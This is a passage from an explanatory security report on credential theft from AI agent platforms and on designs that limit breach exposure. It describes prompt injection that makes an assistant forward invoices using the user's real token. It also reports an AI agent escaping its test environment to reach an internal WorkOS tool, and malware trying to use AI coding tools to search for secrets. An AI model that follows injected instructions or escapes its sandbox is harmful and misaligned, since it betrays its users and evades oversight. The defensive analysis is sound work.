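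The production database was at a different cloud provider and had no public internet connection, but a maintenance job on the shared cluster could reach it over a private network. The job had a database password that allowed more than the job required. When the attacker took control of the cluster, they gained both the network access and the password. They began reading customers' environment variables in bulk at 11:52 UTC, just over nine hours after the first suspicious request.

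Zeabur's monitoring detected none of this. The company learned of the breach 24 hours after that first request, when someone reported abuse of an API key. Its first notice to customers, about six hours later, understated the damage, and it sent a second that afternoon. Lin's account establishes how the attacker reached the database and that they read the variables, but the evidence that customers' keys were misused comes from user reports.

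Like an airline in Kunreuther and Heal's model, each Zeabur customer depended on the others' precautions, and keeping its own software up to date did not protect it. Zeabur had announced in February that it would retire the shared clusters, and it was also retiring the old keys, but existing services were still running on the clusters in August. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists a second Zeabur incident in October, after which the company announced that it would shut down.

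### A stolen session

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with each later request to show that the user has already logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can often get into the account without the password or the login code. The malware on the Context.ai employee's computer took session tokens as well as passwords, according to Trend Micro.

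A stolen session is more dangerous when the website is an AI assistant with built-in connectors, such as Claude. Suppose the Acme employee has connected a mailbox and a file store to one. Like a thief with a platform API key, a thief with the session could ask the assistant to search both without having the token for either. The damage would depend on which accounts the employee had connected and what the connectors could do. Asking the user to confirm risky actions would not help, because the thief could confirm them. Cancelling the mailbox token would protect the mailbox, but the thief could still read past conversations, so the employee would also need to end the session.

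Public evidence about this path is thinner than for the others. In *Stolen AI Tokens Are Becoming the New Cloud Skeleton Key*, a forecast for the security blog AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) gives a 94% probability that by July 2027 stolen AI-service tokens or API keys will be publicly reported as a material cause of harm to an organization in at least two incidents. Two incidents may already qualify, but one of them is anonymous. The forecast also counts API keys, so it could come true even if no sessions are stolen.

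### Misusing a credential without stealing it

An attacker may be able to use a credential without stealing it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. An email to the Acme employee could instruct the assistant to forward every invoice to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the platform attaches the employee's real token to the request and Gmail accepts it.

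In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) distinguish token theft from the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone else. Sender-constrained tokens prevent a thief from using a copied token, but they don't help here because the token's rightful user is making the request. The request also comes from the platform's usual computers, so an application would not see the kind of warning sign Salesforce saw in the Gainsight case. Limits on what the agent may do are more useful, provided that something other than the language model enforces them.

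Dantuluri and Sundi compared four common ways of building agents. They judged that MCP's authorization rules partly protect against the reuse of stolen tokens but do not protect against a confused deputy. The other three, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in protection against either. They tested LangGraph but only inspected code or specifications for the rest. Both researchers work for a company that sells access controls for agents, but the result for MCP is hard to dispute, because checking that a token is genuine does not show why the agent is using it.

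Hostile text usually does less damage than a stolen token store because it reaches one agent at a time and can use only that agent's permissions, though a web page that many agents read could affect many users. If an agent has permission to read secrets, hostile text may also cause it to reveal them to the attacker, who can then use them like any other stolen credentials.

### Platforms with no published way in

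Northflank and Trigger.dev disclosed breaches within three days of each other in the autumn of 2026. Neither said how the attacker had entered, so the breaches can't be assigned to a path, but there is evidence about whether the attackers got customers' credentials.

The attackers obtained at least some of the secrets that customers had stored with Northflank. On October 30 the company told customers, "Assume all environment variables have been decrypted." That was a precaution and does not prove that the attackers read every variable. But Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes a later update in which Northflank acknowledged that users had reported unauthorized use of AI API keys stored there. Cornelißen's *Northflank* (2026) reports that several customers had confirmed this. The number affected was still unknown on November 1. Northflank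 warned people quickly, making the incident public about two hours after an alert from Wiz. Zeabur's first notice came 30 hours after the intrusion there began.

Trigger.dev's second breach was worse for its customers than the one in 2025. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026), the company's November 1 statement, confirms that an attacker gained access to the environment variables of "a subset of organizations". The company emailed the owners of every account it knew was affected. The statement does not establish whether anyone used the credentials or how many organizations were in the subset.

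In October, a researcher's AI agent escaped its test environment and reached an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login services to software companies. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that the incident exposed only sales and support data.

### From one victim to the next

A thief who has copied a platform's credentials still has to find out which ones work and what they give access to. The thieves in the Drift breach searched support tickets for more keys. By late 2026 attackers were testing and sorting stolen credentials very quickly.

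Read and McCarthy of Wiz followed two stolen keys that companies used to run AI models on AWS. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of their theft from the platform that held them, as part of a one-minute sweep of keys from several organizations. For days afterward, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently from a program checking that it still worked. Starting four days after the first test, an attacker used one of the keys to send about 800,000 requests over thirty hours, about 90% of which succeeded.

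Read and McCarthy do not name the platform. They linked the keys to it because most of the earlier traffic on them had come from its servers, and the timing fits. A customer who waited a day for a notice like Zeabur's would have acted far too late to prevent the first test of the keys, but could still have prevented the expensive use that followed.

Unlike those keys, which gave access to AI models and led to large bills, other stolen credentials have opened another company's systems. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attacker who used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing service, between October 14 and 26. Customers had set up their own AWS accounts to trust Qubole's, so the attacker could enter several of them, much as ConnectWise's app credential had opened its clients' tenants. Inside, the attacker collected secrets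 and tested further credentials.

In November an attacker got into the build system of Defang, which makes software-deployment tools, and copied its production credentials and main database. Defang (2026) confirmed the theft 11 days later. It warned customers who had installed its GitHub app that some of the stolen credentials could give access to their repositories and cloud accounts.

Attackers can also get a platform's customer data by breaching a supplier, without needing the platform's credentials. For example, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, warned customers that attackers had read chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces by breaching Fireworks AI, one of its suppliers. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular workspace.

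| Chain | Documented | Suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai to Vercel to Vercel's customers | Token theft, account takeover, reading of customers' variables | Leak of one customer's OpenAI key |
| Trigger.dev to its customers' code, 2025 | Theft of an engineer's credentials | Theft or use of the GitHub app's key |
| Trivy to LiteLLM to its users, March 2026 | Malicious releases of both | How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing access; harm to most exposed organizations |
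| LiteLLM to its users, October 2026 | Stolen key, malicious release, testing of stolen cloud credentials | Identity and number of victims |
| One Zeabur customer to the others | Full route to the database | Number of keys misused |
| Qubole to its customers | Entry to several customers' accounts | How far the credentials found there led |

Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, counted twenty more related incidents by November 23. Wiz, which judged these incidents to be related, sells protection against such attacks. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier behind the October cases, so many of them may be separate break-ins by people using similar tools. To show that one breach caused another, an investigator has to trace a credential from the first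 company to the second, as Vercel did with Context.ai's token.

That kind of evidence would also help settle how dangerous the outward path is. A chain of thefts keeps growing only if the credentials stolen from each breached company open, on average, more than one other company. Most documented chains end after one or two companies. They might really be that short, perhaps because victims replace their keys in time or because thieves prefer to sell AI access. Or investigators might just lose the trail, as Cloudflare did with the invalid token that someone tried there in August 2025.

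## Whether spreading credentials out would be safer

After these thefts, an organization might want to hold its own credentials again. It could run its own tool gateway or workflow tool, or let its developers keep keys on their laptops. Most thefts would then be smaller, but they might be more common, because many organizations guard credentials badly.

### The case for a central platform

The best argument for central platforms is that customers would probably protect their credentials less well on their own. Few would run a hardened server that is monitored overnight. Many would probably paste their keys into plain text files, whereas a platform at least encrypts them and keeps them away from the language model. A platform with thousands of customers can also pay for specialist staff, which a twenty-person firm can't.

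A platform can fix a flaw once for everybody, while people who run software themselves each have to install the update. Censys, which scans the public internet, tracked upgrades to Cleo's file-transfer software. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, reports that a median of 1.9% of servers upgraded each month before late October 2024. The rate jumped to 38.4% when a critical flaw became public, but by January 2025, after a second fix and reports of attacks, only 63% had upgraded. Censys followed four products, and use of the oldest versions of each barely declined in two and a half years. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, describes these old installations as probably abandoned.

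After a theft, a platform can also cancel credentials in bulk, as Composio did with its users' GitHub tokens. This is harder when thieves take keys from a thousand separate laptops, because nobody has a list of what they took.

### The Nx attack

Nx is a tool for building software, and developers download its packages from npm millions of times a week. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises*, attackers exploited a weakness in an automated workflow on Nx's GitHub repository to steal the token used to publish those packages. On August 26, 2025, they began publishing malicious versions. These stayed available for about four to five hours, according to NHIMG, which sells courses on managing machine credentials. Installing one ran a script that searched the machine for GitHub tokens, npm keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it found to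 a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

The victims' credentials were dispersed, but their machines shared a piece of software, so one theft still reached them all.

GitHub deleted most of the new repositories within a day, but GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, could still examine their contents. Its report, *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), counts 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) and GitGuardian's own summary both give 1,079 as the number of developer machines, but the detailed analysis counted repositories that held at least one secret. NHIMG notes that the malware also ran on automated build servers, so the number of developers may be lower.

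About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Deleting the public copy of a secret does not revoke it, and many owners probably did not know they had lost anything. Slow revocation made a second theft possible. On August 28, attackers used GitHub tokens from the first theft that still worked to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. Of those, 11,168 were valid, nearly ten times as many as in the first theft. Wiz counted more than 5,500 repositories from over 400 users and organizations, according to NHIMG. The two companies may have counted over different periods.

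A central store would have made revocation easier, but it would not have prevented most of the theft, because developers need GitHub and npm credentials on their own machines to work. The most common valid secrets were GitHub tokens, which GitGuardian traces to the app that links GitHub to Nx Cloud, a hosted service. A customer of agent middleware also keeps a platform API key somewhere, and similar malware would steal it.

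The attackers also tried to use the victims' AI coding tools to search for secrets. This worked on only 95 of the 366 systems where they tried it, and GitGuardian found that many of the tools had refused.

### Self-run gateways and workflow tools

A gateway on a company's own server should be safer than a laptop, but many operators leave these gateways open to the internet. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI software had grown 63% in nine months. Pogorelec puts the July 2026 total at 267,915 addresses, of which 113,926 ran n8n.

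Hinton reports that Censys, which scans every public IPv4 address, could read the software version on 89% of the n8n servers. Of those, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw (rated 9.0 or higher out of 10) made public between December 2025 and May 2026. The median server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. Operators had a lot to keep up with, since more than 80 n8n flaws came to light in about nine months.

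Censys cautions that exposure does not prove that a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in. Some may be hobby projects with nothing worth stealing. The scan also misses companies' internal servers, which are probably better maintained. The 76% figure therefore describes the more carelessly run self-hosted servers. It still covers about 77,000 servers, each of which may hold keys to several other services.

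Other tools are spreading faster. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026), which used a slightly different count, found that the number of exposed LiteLLM gateways had risen 97% in nine months and that exposure of Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, had risen 169%. CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited includes four in Langflow and one that lets an intruder query LiteLLM's database without logging in.

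Security companies study such attacks with decoy servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes attackers exploiting flaws in LiteLLM to run their own code on the decoys, sometimes to mine cryptocurrency. Some had adapted their tools to find the keys that a running gateway holds. Wiz points out that one LiteLLM gateway can hold keys for every model company it connects to and can also reach internal tools, so a firm that runs its own gateway may still pool all its credentials in one place.

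Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on another network of decoys, where attackers were exploiting a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. An operator who runs four months behind would be much too slow. Decoys measure how quickly attacks arrive, but not how many real companies lose their keys. Wiz and Zenity both sell protection for AI systems.

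### Keys in plain files

Two surveys that Ganesan cites suggest that static keys are still normal in agent tools. One examined 5,205 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% require credentials, 53% rely on long-lived API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. This survey did not measure how carefully users store their credentials.

The other survey searched public GitHub repositories for secrets leaked during 2025. It found 24,008 in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. The rest may have expired, or their owners may have cancelled them. Because the survey covered only public files, it doesn't measure how often keys in private files leak.

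Leaked keys can also stay valid for years when nobody is responsible for cancelling them. tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, a newsletter issue, cites a study of 64,024 leaked AWS keys that found 88% were still active. Their median age was five years, and 84% gave full administrator access. The study accompanied the launch of a product that analyzes leaked keys, but there is still a sharp contrast with Composio, which cancelled most of its users' OAuth tokens within days.

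### The case against pooling

Platforms reduce neglect, but they also attract more effort from attackers because they hold more credentials, which can cancel out their better defenses. A single mistake can also affect every customer. When a firm's own gateway fails, only that firm's agents stop, whereas Composio's mass deletion of keys cut off every customer that had missed the deadline.

Insurance claims show that losses from shared suppliers and software vary widely from year to year. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy-years of claims at At-Bay, a cyber insurer. Its index figures imply that ransomware attacks on a policyholder's vendor or customer that also harmed the policyholder made up about 11% of all claims in 2024, the year of the CDK Global attack, and about 1% in 2025, when there was no comparable event. Anyone judging supplier risk by the 2025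 figure alone would badly underestimate it.

The category was also large in 2023, at about 9%, because criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, file-transfer software that companies ran themselves. So self-run software can cause the same kind of bad year as a central platform.

Over a longer period, a firm's own weak points may still cost it more than its suppliers do. In 2025, 24% of At-Bay's cyberattack claims began with remote-access tools and cost an average of $433,000, while 14% began at a vendor or client and cost an average of $145,000. But the second group mixes small frauds with large breaches, and At-Bay's figures by company size stop at $500 million in revenue, so they are limited evidence about banks.

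### The data that would settle it

Whether spreading credentials out would be safer depends mostly on the share of credentials that each breach exposes and on how the yearly chance of a breach differs between organizations that use hosted platforms and similar ones that run the same tools themselves.

Suppose a firm that runs its own gateway has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that exposes every key it holds. A platform that had a breach every year would still be safer if each breach exposed only 0.3% of its credentials, the share Composio confirmed had leaked, because any given credential would have a 0.3% chance of leaking each year. If each breach exposed every credential, the platform would be safer only if it averaged less than one breach every 50 years. Composio could not establish how far the exposure went beyond the confirmed leaks, so its breach does not show which case is closer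 to the truth.

| What one would need to know | Hosted platforms | Self-run tools and local keys |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches per organization per year | No published rate; known breaches, but no count of all platforms and their customers | No published rate; Censys counts exposed servers, not break-ins |
| Share of credentials exposed in a breach | 0.3% confirmed at Composio, with the true share unknown | No published figure; a thief who controls a gateway can probably get every key it holds |
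| How long stolen credentials keep working | Hours to days for most OAuth tokens at Composio | About half of the Nx secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them |

The closest existing comparison of hosted and self-run products concerns VPNs, which let staff connect to a company network from outside. In the claims from 2021 to early 2025 covered by At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025), businesses that ran a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* attributes part of the advantage of cloud services to central patching, which leaves no customer on an unpatched version.

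This weakly supports the case for central platforms. The comparison group includes firms with no VPN, which could not be attacked through one. Larger firms also file more claims and may be more likely to run their own equipment. And a rare breach of a cloud VPN supplier wouldn't appear in claims data until it happened, when many customers would file claims at once.

Older insurance claims involving email show a similar pattern. At-Bay's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* found significantly fewer incidents among customers using cloud email than among those running their own servers. But claims also varied by host. *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023* reports that Google Workspace customers had about a third as many claims as Microsoft 365 customers. Which host an organization chooses may matter as much as whether it uses one.

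### Three customers

A small firm with no security staff is probably safer with a hosted platform. At-Bay found that firms with under $25 million in revenue were less likely to employ security specialists, and that their average claim rose 26% in 2025 to $180,000. It attributes this partly to attackers who scan for weak equipment and strike whoever owns it, so being small gives little protection. If such a firm ran its own workflow tool, its server might well resemble the median n8n server in the Censys scan.

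Using the platform helps less if the firm leaves old keys on its laptops, connects accounts its agents don't need, or has nobody reading the platform's warnings at weekends. If platform breaches turned out to be frequent and to expose most credentials each time, the firm would do better to give its agents fewer accounts and keep those keys itself.

A bank gains less from a shared platform, because it can hire its own specialists and would lose more if someone read its email. It can also keep a gateway off the public internet, where scans for exposed servers can't reach it. But having staff does not guarantee prompt updates. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,300 security leaders, in which 54% said their organization knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. The figure was 66% at companies with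 $1 billion or more in revenue. Chainguard, which commissioned the survey, sells hardened software components, and the figures are not specific to banks.

The bank also has to decide how fast to update. If it installs each release immediately, it risks installing a malicious one, like those of Nx and LiteLLM. If it waits for months, it leaves known flaws open. A delay of about two days would have avoided the malicious Nx versions, which lasted a few hours, and LiteLLM's in March, which lasted 40 minutes. It would also have been shorter than the five days that Zenity observed. A two-day delay won't always be safe, because Wiz found that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its official disclosure. A bank that can keep to this schedule should probably run its own gateway.

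A software company that resells agent features is choosing for its clients as well as for itself. If it leaves a platform and stores its clients' tokens on its own servers, as Hyperagent did after the Composio breach, it still holds them all in one place. A vendor with 300 clients would be a less tempting target than Composio because its pool of tokens would be smaller, but it would have far fewer people to defend that pool.

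A vendor would probably do better to follow Mintlify and keep in-house the connections that would do the most damage if breached, such as GitHub, and leave the rest on a platform with a separate project for each client. If 11x's reported saving of 380 hours across four connections is typical, building two in-house would take about 190 hours, plus maintenance. The vendor would then have to protect those tokens itself, and a vendor without security staff is in much the same position as the small firm.

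## Designs that limit what a platform breach exposes

No matter who holds the credentials, the system's design largely determines how much a thief gets from one break-in. Most of the protective designs that suppliers promote help against one kind of breach but do little against another, so each design is worth testing against three breaches separately.

Attackers can abuse the credentials a platform holds by copying its token store, compromising its runtime, or stealing a platform API key. Gainsight's 285 old tokens may have come from a copied token store, while Klue and Composio had runtime compromises. A stolen API key lets a thief act through the platform without breaking into it.

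The group that attacked ConnectWise's clients instead had an app credential. Several of the designs below work only if the app credential stays secret.

### Why encryption does not stop a runtime compromise

Encryption makes a copied token store unreadable unless the thief also gets the keys. It does not protect a token while the platform is using it, because services such as Gmail do not accept encrypted tokens.

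Composio's *Security overview* says that the platform "uses credentials during execution". An attacker running code at that point can copy the token in plain text. The attacker may not have to wait for a customer's request, because code that can decrypt one employee's token can usually decrypt others.

A busy platform uses stored credentials constantly. Choubey's figure of 300 million tool calls a month is about 116 calls a second, or 3.3 million during the roughly eight hours of the Composio breach. Many calls come from the same connections and some need no credential, so these figures don't show how many tokens an intruder could have collected. But someone able to watch every call could have collected many without breaking any encryption.

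Stronger ciphers would not limit what a breach exposes. A platform can only make the plain token less useful to a thief or have it decrypted somewhere an intruder in the platform can't reach.

### How long a stolen token lasts

Access tokens often expire within about an hour, so the main danger is the refresh token, which can be exchanged for new ones. Under refresh-token rotation, the application issues a new refresh token each time the platform redeems the old one, and the old one stops working. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes an extra safeguard. If anyone presents a refresh token that has already been redeemed, the application treats this as a sign of theft and cancels the current refresh token as well.

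Suppose Acme's assistant runs only at 2 a.m. each night and its access tokens last an hour. At 2 p.m. on Monday, a thief copies the employee's access token and refresh token, along with the app credential needed to redeem the refresh token. The access token expired at 3 a.m., so only the refresh token could give the thief access.

| What happens next | Without rotation | With rotation and reuse detection |
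|---|---|---|
| The thief first tries the token on Tuesday morning | It works until someone revokes it | It stopped working at 2 a.m.; the attempt cancels the platform's token too |
| The thief redeems it at once and keeps renewing | It works until someone revokes it | Renewal stops at 2 a.m., and the thief's last access token expires by 3 a.m. |
| The employee has stopped using the assistant | It works until someone revokes it | It works until someone revokes it |

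With rotation, the thief has at most 13 hours. The limit is the time until the platform's next refresh plus the lifetime of one access token, so refreshing every hour would cut it to about two hours. Without rotation, there may be no limit. The Drift thieves had about 12 days before Salesforce cancelled the tokens, and the oldest token in the Gainsight file was eight years old.

Rotation would have made most of the tokens in a two-year-old copy like Gainsight's useless, at least for connections in regular use. It is a weak defense against a fast attacker, since the export of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes. It doesn't protect abandoned connections, because the platform never presents the old token and so never triggers the alarm. A platform should delete those connections and revoke their tokens at the application.

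An alarm also interrupts legitimate work. The application cannot determine which of the two parties is the thief, so it cuts off both, and Acme's nightly summary stops until the employee signs in again. A platform can cause the same interruption without any theft if its servers accidentally redeem the same token twice.

The platform cannot impose rotation, because the application issues the tokens. WorkOS explains that refresh tokens for "public clients", programs such as browser apps that cannot keep a secret, must either rotate or work only for their rightful user. This rule does not cover middleware, which runs on servers that can keep a secret. Rotation also does not help with the API keys that many agents still use.

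### Narrower permissions

Narrower scopes reduce the damage from all three breaches because the application enforces them no matter who makes the request. Arcade gives the example of an email-sending tool that asks Google only for permission to send. A thief with that token could send messages in the employee's name but could not read the mailbox. Arcade, which sells this design, concedes that the design does not make the platform's control systems "invincible".

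Scopes are too coarse for some tasks. Acme's assistant needs only today's email, but Google's permission to read messages covers the whole mailbox. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a program ask for more precise access, such as one week of one calendar. The application receiving the request has to understand and enforce it, so this is another design that platforms cannot adopt alone.

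Platforms can restrict their own API keys without outside help. According to Composio's *Security*, an older edition of its documentation, customers can limit the scope of each key. When creating a key, they must also choose whether it may use Proxy Execute, a feature that sends the caller's custom requests to an application with the user's credential attached. Most agents need only ready-made tools, and withholding Proxy Execute from their keys limits what a thief can do with a stolen one.

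### Tokens that work only for their rightful user

A sender-constrained token cannot be used without the cryptographic key it is bound to. The newer of two common binding methods is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF standardized in September 2023.

IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* describes a method whose main aim is to prevent others from using leaked or stolen access tokens. The platform creates a private and public key pair. When it asks for an access token, it includes the public key and a short message signed with the private key, and the application ties the token to that pair. Every later request carries the token and a newly signed message that names the web address and the type of request. The application checks the signature and confirms that it comes from the key tied to the token.

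Mutual TLS does the same job at a lower level. On an ordinary secure connection, only the website proves its identity with a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the platform also presents a certificate, and the application ties the token to that certificate. This suits servers better than browsers. It can be awkward when a company's network equipment ends the secure connection before the request reaches the application, because the equipment must then pass the certificate on.

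Either method gives strong protection against an attacker who copies the token store, but only if the private keys are stored elsewhere, preferably in hardware that never releases them.

DPoP also has a gap that matters for middleware. The standard does not tie a server application's refresh tokens to the new key, because the application already has to prove its identity to redeem them. A thief who has the refresh tokens and the app credential can therefore obtain new access tokens tied to the thief's own key. The platform can close the gap by proving its identity with a private key held in hardware instead of a client secret that an intruder can copy.

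A runtime compromise is harder to deal with because an intruder who cannot copy the private key can still have the platform's hardware sign requests. The intruder can use the tokens only while inside the platform, so removing the intruder ends the misuse unless they have signed messages in advance to use later. Applications can prevent this by requiring each message to include a number they have just issued.

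Sender-constrained tokens don't protect against a stolen platform API key, because the platform makes the request and signs it correctly.

Ganesan proposes giving each agent its own hardware-held key for each service. A person would sign a "mandate" listing the services and actions the agent may use and when the permission ends. High-risk actions would need fresh approval on that person's own device. For services that support the scheme, there would be no shared store of reusable tokens to steal. For the others, a broker would still have to obtain ordinary tokens, so some tokens would still be pooled. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

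### Network allowlists

An allowlist makes a credential work only from approved internet addresses. An application can accept a token only from the platform's addresses, and Composio publishes its addresses for this purpose. A platform can also accept a customer's API key only from that customer's servers.

There is some evidence that accepting tokens only from approved IP addresses works. In August 2025 a thief tried to get into the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity provider, with a stolen Drift token. The attempt failed because Okta accepted Drift's connection only from approved addresses. Other Drift customers with the same kind of token lost data. Salesforce later noticed Gainsight's tokens being used from the wrong computers, and an allowlist would have blocked those requests.

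Allowlists fail against a runtime compromise because the intruder's requests come from the platform's own addresses. They are also weak if the approved range is wide. ConnectWise's backup app normally ran in Microsoft's cloud, so approving that whole cloud would have let in anyone who rented a server there. Similarly, a thief might open an ordinary account on a shared platform and paste in a stolen API key, so that the requests arrive from an approved address.

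Restricting platform API keys by IP address is easier to set up, but it requires stable addresses, as Composio's customers found after its breach. A developer's laptop on hotel Wi-Fi doesn't have one, so keys used on laptops may be both the most likely to leak and the hardest to restrict.

### Who holds the encryption key

Several suppliers let customers keep the master encryption key in their own account at a key-management service such as Amazon's. WorkOS (2025) announced this option for its vault product, and Metorial's *Bring your own KMS keys* (2026) describes a similar one at an agent platform, with secrets encrypted "under keys only you control".

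That phrase is accurate about the key but could mislead a customer about the tokens, whose exposure depends on which computer sees them in plain text. Zep is not a credential platform, but its *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)* explains the usual arrangement, in which the supplier has permission to use the customer's key but never has the key itself. The *Enterprise Key Management glossary* from Workato, an integration platform, likewise describes a key that the customer manages and Workato uses. If the supplier's servers can ask the customer's key service to decrypt data, an intruder on those servers can too.

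Customers still have logs of each use of the key, so they might notice a sudden burst of decryption overnight. They can also make the whole store unreadable by withdrawing the supplier's permission to use the key, without waiting for the supplier to act.

Composio offers a stronger version that decrypts tokens at the customer's end. O'Leary describes a small proxy program that runs in the customer's own cloud account and is the only component to handle tokens in plain text, so an intruder in Composio's systems could not read them. But Composio keeps the control plane, which chooses the calls to make, and an intruder there might be able to send the proxy harmful instructions. The proxy would need its own rules about which requests to carry out.

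O'Leary also claims that when a customer revokes the master key, "every credential goes dead immediately". That is true of the copies in the store, but a token already stolen in plain text would still work.

### Separate tenants, references and customer-run platforms

Fully separate tenants would limit a breach to one customer. Composio's tenants share software, so they did not have that protection in May 2026.

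Many platforms give agents an opaque reference in place of a token. In Composio's *Agent credentials at scale*, the vendor's program receives only an ID for the connected account, and the platform looks up the real token when it makes a call. Malware on the vendor's laptops then finds only the platform key. A thief with that key can still act through the platform, but the platform logs the activity and can stop it by deleting the key. References don't protect against the other two breaches, because the vault behind them still stores the real tokens. Ganesan makes the related criticism that tokens in a vault are still bearer tokens.

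Customers can also run the whole platform themselves. Scalekit's *Self-Hosted Deployment* describes versions for a customer's own cloud account, its own hardware or a network with no outside connection. Composio and Arcade also sell self-hosted versions. Buyers need to check which parts they would host. Arcade warns that the token store stays with Arcade unless the customer hosts the entire system, even if the customer runs its tools on its own servers.

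A customer that runs its own platform is protected from a theft at the supplier, but has to update the platform itself. It also depends on the supplier's releases, and the LiteLLM attackers used such releases to reach companies that ran their own gateways. Even a network with no outside connection occasionally needs new software, but its owner can inspect each release first, and an attacker inside the network would struggle to send anything out.

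### Access through the company's identity provider

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a way for a company's identity provider, which already handles employees' logins, to also approve connections between the applications they use. Parecki works for Okta and Campbell for Ping Identity, which both sell identity services.

Suppose Acme's staff use Okta to sign in to both an AI assistant and Linear, a project tracker. When an employee signs in to the assistant, Okta gives the assistant a signed statement of who the employee is and usually a refresh token. The assistant later sends the statement back to Okta to request access to Linear. Okta checks the rules set by Acme's administrator and, if they allow the connection, returns a signed grant naming the employee, the assistant, Linear and the permitted scopes. The assistant presents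 the grant to Linear together with its own app credential. Linear checks the signature and confirms that it trusts Okta for Acme's accounts, then issues an access token under its own rules. The employee never sees a consent screen for Linear.

In the draft's examples, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and the access token lasts 24 hours. The draft advises the application not to issue a refresh token, so when the access token expires, the assistant requests another grant from the identity provider.

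If an employee connected ten applications to an assistant in the usual way, the assistant's supplier would hold ten refresh tokens. With brokered access it needs only one, from the identity provider. A thief who took that token and the supplier's app credential could reach all ten applications, so its theft is more serious than the theft of any one of the ten. It is also much easier to cancel, since an administrator can do so in one place. After the Composio breach, users had to approve each application again, but with brokered access they would sign in once.

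Cancellation does not take effect instantly, because access tokens already issued keep working until they expire. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) recommends shorter lifetimes for this reason. It adds that an assistant can obtain new grants without involving the user, so the user does not have to log in every hour when tokens last an hour. Unattended work can still be cut off, however. In the draft's example, the identity provider's refresh token lasts 14 days, and if it did not renew with use, Acme's nightly summary would stop before the end of a three-week holiday.

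While inside the assistant's live systems, an intruder could request grants for any signed-in employee. Parecki and colleagues allow grants to be tied to a private key with DPoP, and an application must refuse a key-bound grant that arrives without proof of the key. But the binding is optional, and an application may issue an ordinary bearer token for a grant with no key attached.

The Model Context Protocol uses this method in its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension. InfoQ (2026) reports that the project aims to replace separate consent prompts for each server with a single sign-in. That mainly serves convenience and central control, and protection against theft is a side effect.

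According to Model Context Protocol, the method is useful only when the identity provider, the AI application and the server behind it all work together. It doesn't help a firm with no identity provider, or an employee who connects a private Gmail account.

### The designs compared

| Design | Copied token store | Runtime compromise | Stolen platform API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption under the platform's keys | Unreadable unless the thief also gets the keys | No protection | No protection |
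| Short lifetimes and rotation | Copies stop working at the next refresh, except for idle connections | Helps only once the intruder is out | No protection |
| Narrower scopes | Less access per token | Less access per token | Less access per token |
| Sender-constrained tokens | Useless without the private key, if the app credential is safe | Intruder can use tokens only from inside | No protection |
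| Allowlist at the application | Blocks use from elsewhere | No protection | No protection |
| Allowlist on platform keys | No protection | No protection | Blocks use from elsewhere |
| Customer's key, platform decrypts | Unreadable unless the thief can also use the key | No protection until the customer withdraws permission | No protection |
| Customer's key, customer decrypts | Unreadable | Intruder can't read tokens but might misuse them through the proxy | No protection |
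| Separate tenants | One customer's tokens | One customer, if the separation holds | One customer's users |
| Opaque references | No protection | No protection | Thief can act through the platform but not take tokens |
| Customer-run platform | One customer's tokens | One customer, unless a malicious update reaches all | One customer's users |
| Identity-provider brokering | Fewer tokens, each opening more applications | Intruder can request access while inside; one place to cut it off | No protection |

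Most designs don't limit what a thief can do with a stolen platform key, because the platform treats the thief as a legitimate caller. An allowlist on the key and a separate project for each client limit the damage from a stolen key the most. A vendor can set up both, along with narrower scopes, without waiting for Google or Salesforce to change anything. The most effective defenses against a runtime compromise are harder to adopt, because the customer has to run something itself or the application has to support a new standard.

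### What is in use now

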